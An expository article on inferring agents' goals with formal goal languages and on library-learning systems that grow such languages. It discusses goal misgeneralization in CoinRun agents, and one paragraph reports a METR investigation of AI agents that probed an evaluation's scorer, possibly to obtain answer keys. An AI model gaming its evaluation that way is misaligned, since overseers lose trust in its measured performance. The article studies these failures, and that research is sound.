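# Library learning and growing grammars: can a language for describing goals expand beyond its designers' vocabulary?

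## What is a goal language, and why might it be too small?

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People do this constantly and with little effort. For example, a passer-by who sees a woman patting her pockets outside a locked door concludes that she wants to get in. Psychologists build models of this ability. Roboticists want machines to learn a chore from one or two demonstrations, and AI safety researchers want to know what a trained system is pursuing, which can differ from what its developers meant to teach it. In each of these fields, someone has to decide what can count as a goal before any inference starts.

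A goal language records that decision. It consists of primitives, which are symbols that the language treats as single units, and rules for combining them into expressions that a computer can evaluate on behaviour. Such an expression is called a goal program. It takes a state or a whole trajectory and returns either a reward or success or failure. The starting language is the set of primitives and rules that the designers supply before any learning. If the language cannot express a certain goal, a method that uses it to infer goals from behaviour will return some other goal, however much behaviour it observes. Several kinds of method invent new primitives from data and might repair the omission, but how far they can is an open question.

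### Inferring a goal program

Most computational work treats goal inference as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Write $g$ for a candidate goal and $b$ for the observed behaviour. Then

$$P(g \mid b) \propto P(b \mid g)\,P(g).$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observed behaviour. On the right, $P(b \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would behave this way, and $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the behaviour is observed. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the posteriors add up to one. Because that sum includes only the listed goals, they receive all the probability even when every one of them fits the behaviour badly.

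The likelihood requires a model of how an agent with a goal acts, and most models assume the agent is approximately rational. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the estimated cost of the shortest path to the goal that begins with that action, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses the action with the lowest $Q$. The choice of prior varies more. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives a higher prior probability to goals closer to the agent. For a game in which the goals were English words, Zhi-Xuan and her co-workers based the prior on word frequencies. When goals are programs, a grammar can define the prior.

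An agent starts in cell 2 of a ten-cell corridor. A key lies in cell 3, a locked door fills cell 6, and a coin lies in cell 10, against the right wall. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it and opens the door by walking into it with the key in hand. A small goal language for this corridor has eight primitives, chosen by its designers. Five describe the state: `at-key`, `has-key`, `at-door`, `door-open` and `at-coin`. The other three, `and`, `then` and `not`, build new descriptions from these. The goal "Fetch the key, open the door, get to the coin" is written `then(has-key, then(door-open, at-coin))`.

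A grammar can generate goals at random. It begins with one empty slot and fills it with any of the eight primitives, each with probability 1/8. Choosing `and` or `then` opens two further slots, `not` opens one, and the five state descriptions open none. The process stops when no slot is empty, which must eventually happen because a primitive opens only 5/8 of a slot on average. A program of $n$ primitives thus has prior probability $8^{-n}$, and its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, is $3n$. The program `at-coin` takes 3 bits and the three-part program above takes 15. Both predict the same walk, since the only way to the coin leads past the key and through the door. Observing the walk therefore cannot tell us which program is the goal, but the prior favours the shorter one by a factor of $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

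Richer languages depend even more on the prior. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) infer a demonstrator's intent from one to three demonstrations and express it as Python programs that a robot can run in a new room. They point out that many programs in such an expressive class describe the same demonstration, so the search degenerates without a prior.

Python can express any computation, but a program can compute only from the inputs it receives. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses Python, with a language model drafting candidate programs and a Bayesian update weighing each against the agent's past actions. In the system of Zandonati and colleagues, every program must return a task specification made of spatial relations such as in, on and holding, with constraints such as upright, and the planner can only pick, move and place objects. The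 programs can consult a vision-language model to find, say, the fluffy objects in a scene, which extends the vocabulary considerably. But if a demonstrator's whole aim were to stir the soup, the system would presumably still infer that they wanted the spoon in the pot.

A goal language can be too small in expressive power or in reach. Its expressive power is the set of goals it can state with expressions of any length. Its reach is the set of goals that a search with a fixed budget will actually find, which can be small even when expressive power is large. The word game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is about reach. Observers watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. Earlier versions of the task gave observers 5 to 20 candidate words, but this one allowed any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities per scene. Their algorithm completes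 partial words into plausible candidates and then discards those that would make the stacking irrational. Its guesses overlapped with people's slightly more than those of an exact calculation over the full list did (0.33 to 0.36 against 0.31, where 1 is perfect overlap), and it used a fraction of the computation. This improves how candidate goals are generated, but every candidate still comes from a dictionary, so the algorithm would fail if a player spelled an unlisted surname.

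Gaps in expressive power can be harder to see. In the standard language of reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent maximises the discounted sum. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall a 2021 proof that no such function can express some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and the goal is to turn the same way at both. Left-left and right-right should each score higher than left-right and right-left. But if the state doesn't record the first turn, a route's score is one number for the first turn plus another for the second. The two acceptable routes then have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both score higher. Adding the direction of the first turn to the state solves the problem by expanding the language's vocabulary.

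### A goal language in use

In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues first collected goals from people and then wrote them in a language of the researchers' own design. Participants played a two-dimensional game similar to Angry Birds, choosing the power and angle of a single shot that sends a blue ball among bins, shelves, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. On each of five levels, they explored, invented a goal, described it in words, assigned points to its conditions and recorded at least six attempts at it. After exclusions, the researchers had 394 goals.

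Their language has three operators for time. `once` checks whether a condition held at any moment of the flight, `at-end` checks whether it holds when everything has come to rest, and `then` checks whether a series of conditions held in order. These operators contain logical conditions on the objects, and a scoring section counts successes and does arithmetic on the counts. One participant wanted the ball in the grey basket, with a bonus for breaking boxes. In the language, this becomes an `at-end` condition worth ten points and a `once` condition worth two. A language model first translated every description, and the researchers checked and corrected the translations.

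To infer a player's goal, they used a simulator to try every possible shot, which was practical because the game has only 100 settings of power and 360 of angle. For each goal they scored all 36,000 shots, smoothed the scores so that a near miss earned some credit, and turned the scores into a probability for each shot. The likelihood of a goal is the product of the probabilities of the player's recorded shots. They tested the method on 354 of the goals by drawing sets of two to eight made for the same level and inferring which one had produced a given player's demonstrations. They identified the right goal at rates well above chance for every set size.

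The method only had to choose from a list of goals that always included the true one. The researchers set no prior over goals, leaving that for later work, so $P(g)$ drops out of the formula. The result is good evidence that goal programs carry enough information to tell one listed goal from another, but it doesn't show whether the method could come up with an unlisted goal. Davidson and colleagues name open-ended synthesis of goal programs as a next step.

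An earlier, less visible restriction was that participants had to invent goals that were objectively measurable and reasonably achievable, partly to ensure that the formal language could represent them. The fit between the 394 human goals and the language is therefore partly a result of these rules. The researchers acknowledge that goals in ordinary life often have subjective or fuzzy criteria. In a related study, *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) translated by hand 98 games that people had invented for a simulated bedroom, and remarked that the translation probably lost some information. The lost information would tend to be whatever the language could not express.

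### The coin at the right wall

Suppose the corridor's designers rewarded their agent in training for reaching the coin, and always put the coin against the right wall. The agent may have learned to go for the coin, but it may just as well have learned to reach the right wall. No combination of the eight primitives expresses that goal, as a later section proves.

Suppose an observer uses this language to infer the agent's goal. The observer assumes that the agent steps towards its goal nine times in ten, and wanders left or right with equal chance after reaching it. The observer gives the same prior to each of the five goals that a single primitive can state. After the agent walks once from cell 2 to cell 10, `at-coin` holds 82 per cent of the posterior among these goals, and after a second such walk it holds 98 per cent. Then somebody moves the coin to cell 1, behind the agent, and the agent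 still walks to cell 10. If the goal were `at-coin`, eight steps directly away from the coin would have a likelihood of one in a hundred million, so its posterior falls to nearly zero. More than 99 per cent of the posterior moves to `at-door` and `door-open`, which explain the first half of each walk but not the second, which would be aimless wandering. "Reach the right wall", which is not among the five goals, would fit the three walks over a thousand times better than either.

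The posterior is now split between two goals instead of favouring one, but its probabilities still sum to 1, and nothing in it shows that both goals fit badly. An observer who saw only the posterior would conclude that the agent cares about the door and would have no hint that a goal is missing. The standard remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but this creates other difficulties.

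The corridor simplifies an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents could still get through levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the example to explain one of the ways AI systems can become misaligned.

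To find out what the agent pursued instead of the coin, the researchers tested two candidates, "move right" and "move to the wall", in levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It walked through all 114 times, which supports "move right". But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to standing at the wall, so two parts of the same trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that other objectives might also explain the behaviour, and that one plausible substitute was enough for their purposes. That is fair, since they wanted to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but identifying which goal it learned would take more work. The paper also defines a posterior over objectives, using the formula above with reward functions in place of goal programs. The researchers used a small grid where each possible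 goal was to reach a particular square, and computed the probability that a path came from an agent with some such goal rather than from a policy without one. They concede that in general a useful prior over objectives is hard to define.

Later experiments complicated the case. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin moved, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's success is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If that is right, a language with a primitive for the coin and none for the wall would describe such an agent poorly, because it contains a distinction that the agent does not make and lacks one that governs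 its behaviour.

More varied training helps. In the original experiment, randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins everywhere. But someone must already suspect that the coin's position matters in order to vary it.

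Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the same thing on a larger scale. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The agents then chose between pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes never used in training. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape counted for more than colour, and preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent trained on red crosses therefore ends up with something like a graded preference for crosses and, to a lesser degree, for red, which the primitive `at-red-cross` would misstate. Brown and Young chose to vary colour and shape, so their experiment would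 not have revealed a preference along a dimension they held fixed.

More data from the same environment would not help either. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers the general case. It concerns two goals that make the same policies optimal in every training environment but differ greatly in some other environment. If the training procedure may return any capable agent that does well on the first goal in training, it may return one that pursues the second goal, and this agent will do very badly on the first goal in that other environment. The training walks in the corridor have exactly this structure.

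### Goals that nobody has listed

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of science. Kyle Stanford (2006) calls it the problem of unconceived alternatives. A hypothesis may fit the evidence and yet be missing from the comparison because nobody has thought of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he grants that our present theories do much better on the evidence than any rivals we have produced, but he is concerned about the rivals we have not produced. The evidence available to Aristotelian physicists also supported the later Cartesian and Newtonian mechanics, but no one at the time had conceived of those theories. From many such episodes, he infers that today's best theories probably have equally well supported rivals too. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, writes as a scientific realist and sees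 this as a version of the old thesis that data underdetermine theories, combined with a historical argument of the same form as the "pessimistic induction" from past theories that people believed and later rejected. The strength of the historical argument is disputed, but it matters less for goal inference because a goal language is explicitly defined. Whether it can state a given goal has a definite answer, whereas nobody has a grammar of all the theories physicists can think of.

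The difficulty also arises outside toy corridors. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR judged that the agents in a July intrusion had mainly sought to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. An earlier account, relayed by The Decoder, had given stealing answer keys as the motive.

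An observer with a fixed list cannot recognise a missing goal until someone thinks to add it. A method that invents primitives might do better, depending on two things. The first is whether it can start from the eight corridor primitives, see enough behaviour, and end up with a vocabulary in which "reach the right wall" is a goal program. The second is whether its new primitives let the language state goals it could not state before. A new primitive may only make a familiar goal shorter to write, and so more probable and easier to find.

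## How does compressing solved problems produce new primitives?

Programmers who keep writing the same few lines usually move them into a named function. Library learning automates this. It takes a collection of programs, finds pieces of code that recur in them, and adds the most useful piece to the language as an abstraction, a new primitive defined in terms of existing ones. The primitives and abstractions available at any stage make up the library. In goal inference, the collection would be goal programs that an observer has already inferred for various agents, and an abstraction might be a condition that many of those goals share.

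Most methods choose abstractions by compression. A good abstraction makes the whole collection of solutions shorter, even after adding the length of its own definition. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea and also finds the programs it compresses. Developers still compare later systems with it.

### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder starts with an initial language and a set of training tasks, typically 100 to 200. A task may consist of a few inputs with their correct outputs, and a program solves it by producing the correct output for every input. The system then repeats three phases: search, abstraction, and training the network that guides the search. Ellis and colleagues call these waking, abstraction and dreaming, after theories of how sleep consolidates memory.

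During the search phase the library stays fixed. A neural network uses a task's examples to estimate how likely each program is to solve the task. The system tries programs from most to least likely and keeps up to five solutions per task, preferring those that are short in the current language. The abstraction phase then holds the solutions fixed and changes the library.

In the last phase, half of the network's training data consists of real tasks with the solutions found so far. For the other half, the system runs random programs built from the library to produce new problems, then solves them with the same search as before. The network learns to predict these solutions. A hundred tasks are too few to train a neural network, but the system can use the library to generate unlimited new problems.

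The network and the library make search easier in complementary ways. The difficulty of a search grows roughly as breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is program length and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each point in the program. An abstraction reduces depth because one symbol replaces several, but it adds one more choice at every point. The network reduces breadth by giving most choices a low probability.

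The abstraction phase minimises a description length. Write $L$ for a candidate library, $x$ for a task, and $\rho$ for any permitted rewriting of a solution to that task. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\log_2 P(L) + \sum_x \min_\rho \left[-\log_2 P(x \mid \rho) - \log_2 P(\rho \mid L)\right].$$

The term before the sum is the number of bits needed to write down the library, which keeps the system from adding every fragment it finds. The sum is the number of bits needed to write each solution in its shortest form with that library. For tasks with inputs and outputs, $P(x \mid \rho)$ is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it doesn't, so it adds no bits for a correct solution. In goal inference, $P(x \mid \rho)$ would be the likelihood of the behaviour given the goal. DreamCoder adds the abstraction that lowers the total most, then looks for another, and stops when no addition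 lowers it further. A task that the search failed to solve has no program to rewrite, so it doesn't influence the new vocabulary.

### Compressing ten goals by hand

Suppose an observer has inferred the goals of ten agents in the corridor. Each goal program is eight tokens long, where a token is one use of a primitive. One of them is `then(has-key, then(and(at-door, not(door-open)), at-coin))`, which means "fetch the key, stand at the closed door, get to the coin". At 3 bits per token, as before, each program takes 24 bits, and all ten take 240.

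Six of the ten programs contain the four-token fragment `and(at-door, not(door-open))`. Suppose we make it a ninth primitive and call it `at-closed-door`. One token then replaces four in six places, so the ten programs shrink from 80 tokens to 62. With nine symbols to choose from, each token takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits instead of 3, so the programs take about 196.5 bits. Defining the new primitive takes four tokens of the old language, or 12 bits. The total is about 208.5 bits, which is 31.5 fewer than before.

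We can also use the calculation to compare rival abstractions. In the table, the two-token fragment occurs only in the same six programs, the six-token fragment occurs in three of them, and the complete program, given above, occurs once.

| New primitive | Tokens in its definition | Uses | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 240.0 |
| `not(door-open)` | 2 | 6 | 240.6 |
| `and(at-door, not(door-open))` | 4 | 6 | 208.5 |
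| `then(and(at-door, not(door-open)), at-coin)` | 6 | 3 | 224.0 |
| one complete program | 8 | 1 | 255.4 |

A short fragment saves too few bits per use to offset those added by its definition and the extra symbol. A long one saves more per use but has fewer uses. The best fragment does reasonably well on both savings per use and number of uses. If the four-token fragment had occurred only twice, adding it would have raised the total to 246.6 bits. It starts to reduce the total at three uses.

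This version assumes that any symbol can appear in any position and that all symbols are equally likely. DreamCoder learns how often each primitive occurs, so that common ones take fewer bits, and uses types to rule out invalid combinations. The same trade-off remains with these refinements, though the numbers change.

The rewritten program for the key, the closed door and the coin has five tokens and is 15.8 bits long instead of 24. The four programs without the fragment are each 1.4 bits longer than before, which matters when they are compared with a goal that uses it.

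### Refactoring before compressing

In the corridor example, the shared fragment appears word for word in six programs, but often the shared part is hidden. Ellis and colleagues describe two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number. Both apply an operation to each element, which is what the standard function `map` does. But in each program the operation is written inside the code that steps through the list, so no useful fragment is identical in both.

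DreamCoder represents programs in the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, and $\lambda z.\, z + z$ is the function that doubles its argument. To evaluate $(\lambda z.\, z + z)\; x$, a computer substitutes $x$ for $z$ and obtains $x + x$. Refactoring reverses this step by rewriting $x + x$ as $(\lambda z.\, z + z)\; x$, which computes the same thing but separates the operation from the element. In this form, the two list programs differ only in the function they apply to each element, and the rest of each program is `map`.

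The same step produces abstractions with blanks. Suppose that two more of the corridor's ten programs contain `and(has-key, not(at-door))`, which has the same shape as the fragment about the door. Two backward steps, one for each blank, expose the common form `and(x, not(y))`, or "x but not y". The new form fits eight places instead of six, but each use must still include x and y, so it takes three tokens instead of four. The total saving is only eight tokens, less four for the definition, so `at-closed-door` remains the better choice.

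A program has infinitely many refactorings, so DreamCoder allows at most three evaluation steps between a program and its rewritten form. Even so, the `map` example has about $10^{14}$ refactorings. DreamCoder stores them in a version space, a data structure that keeps each shared part only once. This reduces the number of nodes to about a million and the computing time to minutes, but the structure still grows exponentially with the number of steps allowed.

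Ellis and colleagues report that a bound of three refactoring steps caused no loss of performance. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023) later found that the bound did matter on a set of functional programming exercises. With three steps, DreamCoder found `map` and two similar functions in under 40 minutes but missed `fold` and `unfold`, the general functions for consuming and building a list. With four steps, it found all five but took about two and a half days. An abstraction can therefore be definable in the starting language and useful for the tasks, but be missed because the search for refactorings stopped too early.

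### What DreamCoder could do

DreamCoder's results date from 2020, and faster algorithms for both search and compression now exist. The results are still good evidence of how much a library can expand the range of problems a system can solve.

A typical text-editing task is to work out from examples how to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." DreamCoder's starting language had general functions for handling lists but none specific to text editing. Ellis and colleagues trained it on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved four (3.7 per cent) before training and 79.6 per cent afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best program in the competition had solved 82.4 per cent with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3 per cent with the same resources.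 The gain didn't come only from remembering the training tasks, because the test problems came from a different source.

Abstractions can also build on one another. On list problems, the system first learned `filter`, which keeps only the elements that pass a test. It used `filter` to define the maximum of a list, the maximum to define the nth largest element, and the nth largest element to sort lists. Blind search in the starting language would have needed more than $10^{72}$ years to find a sorting program.

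For physics, Ellis and colleagues gave their system numerical data from 60 laws and identities on revision sheets for American school and medical-entrance exams. The starting language had arithmetic and a few functions on lists. After eight cycles the system had found programs for 93 per cent of the 60. It had also learned vector sums, inner products and a general inverse-square form, which it used for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. The 60 were the training set, so the figure shows how far the search got with a growing library, but not how well the library would work on new laws.

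The before-and-after comparisons combine the effects of the library and the trained network. To separate them, the researchers tested versions of the system that lacked one or the other, along with several older methods. One of these methods enumerated programs for 24 hours per task, testing up to 400 million of them. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. The gap was widest for drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, where it solved nearly all the tasks and no alternative solved more than 60 per cent.

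Two of the comparison systems, one with a neural network to guide the search and one without, memorised solutions by adding every program they found to the library whole, without compression. They are a useful control because any growing library gives a system more material to reuse. The full system did better than both. The corridor example suggests why memorising is wasteful. Adding all ten goal programs as primitives would reduce each to a single token, but the total would be 281.7 bits, more than with no library, and no part of any program would be available for an eleventh goal.

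Ellis and colleagues also found that systems whose libraries had more layers of abstraction tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.79. The extra layers may well help, but the causation could also run the other way, since a system that solves more tasks has more code to compress.

How much the designers must supply is less clear. In the experiment with the fewest starting concepts, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 version of Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming exercises and reinvented `fold` and `unfold`, using about a year of processor time. They think that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and recommend starting with a rich stock of concepts like those that children bring to learning. Under that approach, designers would still supply much of the vocabulary.

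### Searching for the abstraction directly

Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that finding the single abstraction that compresses best is NP-complete even in a much simplified setting, so no known method is fast in every case. DreamCoder generates a vast set of rewritten programs and looks for what they have in common, but it runs out of memory on long programs.

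Stitch, Bowers and colleagues' tool, constructs the abstraction directly. It starts from a single blank and fills in one piece at a time, for example `and(??, ??)`, then `and(at-door, ??)`. At each stage it keeps a list of the places in the collection that the partial abstraction matches. Filling in a blank makes the abstraction more specific, so the list never grows.

Stitch can therefore calculate an upper bound on what any completion of a partial abstraction could save. At most, a completion could reduce every matching piece of code to nothing, so the bound is the total size of those pieces. If the bound is below the saving from the best abstraction found so far, Stitch discards the partial abstraction and all its completions. This standard technique, called branch and bound, never discards the best answer.

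In the corridor, `at-closed-door` removes three tokens in each of six places and takes four to define, a net saving of 14 tokens. Suppose the partial abstraction `and(has-key, ??)` matches only the two programs that contain `and(has-key, not(at-door))`. The two matching expressions total eight tokens, so no abstraction beginning `and(has-key, ...)` can save more than eight. That is less than 14, so Stitch drops all such abstractions without constructing any.

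Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on the programs from DreamCoder's experiments. Stitch was between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries compressed the programs as well or better in four of the five domains. In the fifth, list problems, they were usually better but sometimes worse.

Bowers and colleagues then tested Stitch and DreamCoder on eight collections of 250 programs each for drawing objects and building towers, with average program lengths of 76 to 189 symbols. Stitch took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds, while DreamCoder found no abstractions in several hours with 256 gigabytes of memory. To see whether the abstractions worked on new programs, they learned each library from 80 per cent of a collection and tested it on the rest. For drawings of nuts and bolts, the library made the training programs 12 times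 shorter and the unseen ones 11.6 times shorter. For castles, the figures were 2.57 and 2.55. The abstractions transfer well, at least to programs of the same family.

Stitch compares code symbol by symbol and does not run evaluation backwards, so it cannot discover some functions that take other functions as arguments. This is why it sometimes did worse than DreamCoder on lists. In a further experiment, Bowers and colleagues performed a single backward step and then applied a prototype of Stitch to the result. In less than an hour, this recovered all five functions that DreamCoder had taken two and a half days to find.

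### Programs that mean the same thing

An observer might write the condition about the closed door as `and(at-door, not(door-open))` in four programs and as `and(not(door-open), at-door)` in two. The two expressions hold in the same states, but a method that compares symbols would count four uses instead of six. The best total in the corridor would then be 227.6 bits instead of 208.5.

*BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by giving the compressor a list of equations for the domain. In the corridor, one equation might be `and(x, y) = and(y, x)`. The tool applies the equations to the programs in every possible way and stores the results in an e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions together and shares their common parts. This lets it represent even infinitely many variants in a finite space.

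The tool then looks for patterns by anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. It compares them from the top down and puts a variable wherever they differ. For $2+1$ and $3+1$, the result is $X+1$. Working from pairs avoids useless abstractions that would occur only once or be more general than the programs require.

Cao and colleagues use a small example to show that symbol-by-symbol matching can be fragile. Three drawing programs with a total of 208 nodes, roughly equivalent to tokens in the corridor example, shrink to 72 nodes using one function that draws a polygon of any size. Two of the hexagons in these programs include a pointless instruction to scale the figure by 1. When the researchers removed such instructions, the programs shrank to 196 nodes, but the compressed version grew to 81 because the plain hexagons no longer matched the scaled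 polygons. Given an equation stating that any figure equals itself scaled by 1, their system, babble, compressed the programs to 72 nodes again.

On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster, even though it used one processor core and DreamCoder used eight. The equations improved the compression ratio on each of four large collections of drawings, for example from 9.2 to 10.9 for nuts and bolts and from 5.3 to 7.1 for gadgets.

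The researchers wrote the equations themselves: 14 for lists, 8 for physics and between 7 and 17 for each set of drawings. Among DreamCoder's domains, they chose the two they understood best. Anyone applying the method to goals would have to know which goal programs are interchangeable. That is easy for `and`, but a careless `then(x, y) = then(y, x)` would treat "fetch the key, then open the door" as the same goal as its reverse. babble therefore finds more of what the programs have in common because people give it additional knowledge.

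### Language models and named abstractions

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) replaces much of DreamCoder's search with a language model. The model proposes programs based on each task's English description, the current library and some solved examples. An enumerative search like DreamCoder's then looks for further solutions, and Stitch compresses the solutions from both. Stitch is fast enough that LILO can discard the library after each round and derive it again from the starting language, which removes poor abstractions from early rounds.

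Stitch gives its abstractions labels such as `fn_42`, which are uninformative to a language model. LILO therefore shows each abstraction and some examples of its use to another language model, which writes a name and a short description. In one text-editing run, Stitch extracted an expression that matched a, e, i, o or u, and the model named it `vowel_regex`. Grand and colleagues point out that finding this expression by enumeration would have meant searching $26^5$ combinations of letters, about 12 million.

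They tested the full system and versions with some parts removed on text editing, questions about scenes of simple objects, and drawing. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks each version solved over three runs.

| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and enumerative search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
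| Language model and Stitch, no descriptions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model and Stitch, with descriptions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (all parts) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Giving the language model a compressed library without descriptions lowered its performance in all three domains, with a 23-point drop in text editing. Adding descriptions recovered about ten of those points. Compression had made the programs shorter in bits but harder for the model to use, so description length is not always a good guide to what is easy for a particular search method. The model was OpenAI's Codex, now several generations old, and the size of the drop may be different for current models.

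LILO had the highest average in every domain, but its lead over the language model with enumerative search was half a point in text editing and less than that on scenes. Its 11-point lead in drawing is weaker evidence than it looks, because its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 22 points. A second test gives stronger evidence that the libraries themselves are valuable. Grand and colleagues froze each library and ran a plain enumerative search with no natural-language guidance. In text editing, that search solved 22.0 per cent of tasks with the starting language, 41.6 per cent with DreamCoder's library and 64.3 per cent with LILO's.

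The descriptions were not always right. One drawing function was described as doubling a length that stayed constant. Such errors would be serious in a library of goals, because people would read the names to find out what an agent was trying to do, and a wrong name could mislead them even if the program were correct.

These methods are still the common starting point for research on library learning. Grand and colleagues used Stitch even in the version of DreamCoder they compared with LILO. In 2026, Hernandez Cano and colleagues treat DreamCoder and Stitch as the established approaches. They also cite a system from the same year by Ren and co-workers that combines e-graphs with parsing to find reusable patterns in jazz harmony.

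### Past tasks or future ones

All of these systems choose abstractions that compress programs they already have. Someone who infers goals, however, needs a vocabulary for the next agent, and if agents' goals change over time, the best vocabulary for past goals may not be the best for future ones. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked whether people optimise for the past or the future.

Their 60 participants built black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a helper and use it in later trials, much as a system adds an abstraction to its library, and nearly everyone did. Participants took about four steps per pattern on average, while solutions without helpers needed about nine.

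Half of the participants worked through 14 patterns in which each new one extended an earlier one, so saving what had been useful before was a good strategy. The other half had 16 patterns in groups of four. Within a group, each pattern combined the same hidden shape with another basic shape by adding the two, subtracting one from the other, taking their overlap, or inverting the hidden shape and adding the other. None of the four was a convenient starting point for the others, so it was better to save the hidden shape.

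A learner that compresses past solutions has trouble noticing this in time. Hernandez Cano and colleagues score a helper by multiplying its size by the number of places where it occurs, which gives $4 \times 6 = 24$ for the closed-door fragment. After the first pattern in a group, the hidden shape and the complete solution have typically each occurred once, so the complete solution scores higher because it is larger. A person who has realised that patterns come in groups has a reason to save the smaller piece.

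The researchers compared the participants' most popular helpers with those of an algorithm modelled on DreamCoder and those of a language model, GPT-5.2. They measured how well each set compressed the solutions to the entire sequence, including patterns still to come. In the cumulative sequence, the participants' and the algorithm's helpers both compressed the solutions nearly as well as the best set chosen with hindsight. In the grouped sequence, the participants' helpers again came close to the best set, but the algorithm's did worse. The language model's helpers did worse than the participants' in both sequences.

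Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions for the tasks they expect, which they call prospective compression. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. They pooled the helpers of 30 people and kept the most frequent ones, which removes individual mistakes, then compared the result with the output of a single deterministic algorithm. A typical participant may have chosen less well than the pool. People might also save simple parts that look reusable out of habit, without predicting anything, and a language model's habits are only a rough stand-in for human ones.

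The study defines a prospective learner but does not build one. Such a learner needs a probability for each set of solutions that future tasks might require, and the definition does not specify where these probabilities come from. In the corridor, the observer would have to predict which goals the next agents will have before deciding whether the language should include `at-closed-door`.

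## How do nonparametric Bayesian grammars decide when to add a rule?

When an observer compresses past goals, a fragment such as `at-closed-door` is either added to the language or left out. In the corridor, adding it shortened the total description only from the third use onward. Nonparametric Bayesian grammars have no such cut-off. They store every piece they build, give each a probability that rises with use, and always reserve some probability for new pieces. They also predict what the next agent will want, assuming that future agents resemble past ones.

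*Fragment Grammars* (O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses "nonparametric" for models whose size can grow with the data, so that nobody has to choose it in advance. These models still have parameters. The designers of an ordinary goal grammar might allow it twenty rules, and they would have to choose that number before seeing any behaviour. A nonparametric grammar might store three subgoals after observing ten agents and seven or eight after observing a thousand.

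### The Chinese restaurant process

Suppose an observer has recorded one subgoal from each of ten agents in the corridor. Six are the closed-door fragment `and(at-door, not(door-open))`, two are `and(has-key, not(at-door))`, and two others occur once each. The observer wants to know how likely the eleventh agent is to have each of these four subgoals, and how likely it is to have a new one.

One derivation, which *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2017) follows, starts with a fixed number of bins and lets that number go to infinity. Each of $K$ bins stands for a subgoal that nobody has specified yet. At the start, the observer considers all bins equally likely and gives this opinion the weight of $\alpha$ observations in total, or $\alpha/K$ per bin. (In statistical terms, this is a Dirichlet prior.) After $n$ real observations, $k$ of them in a particular bin,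 the probability that the next one falls there is

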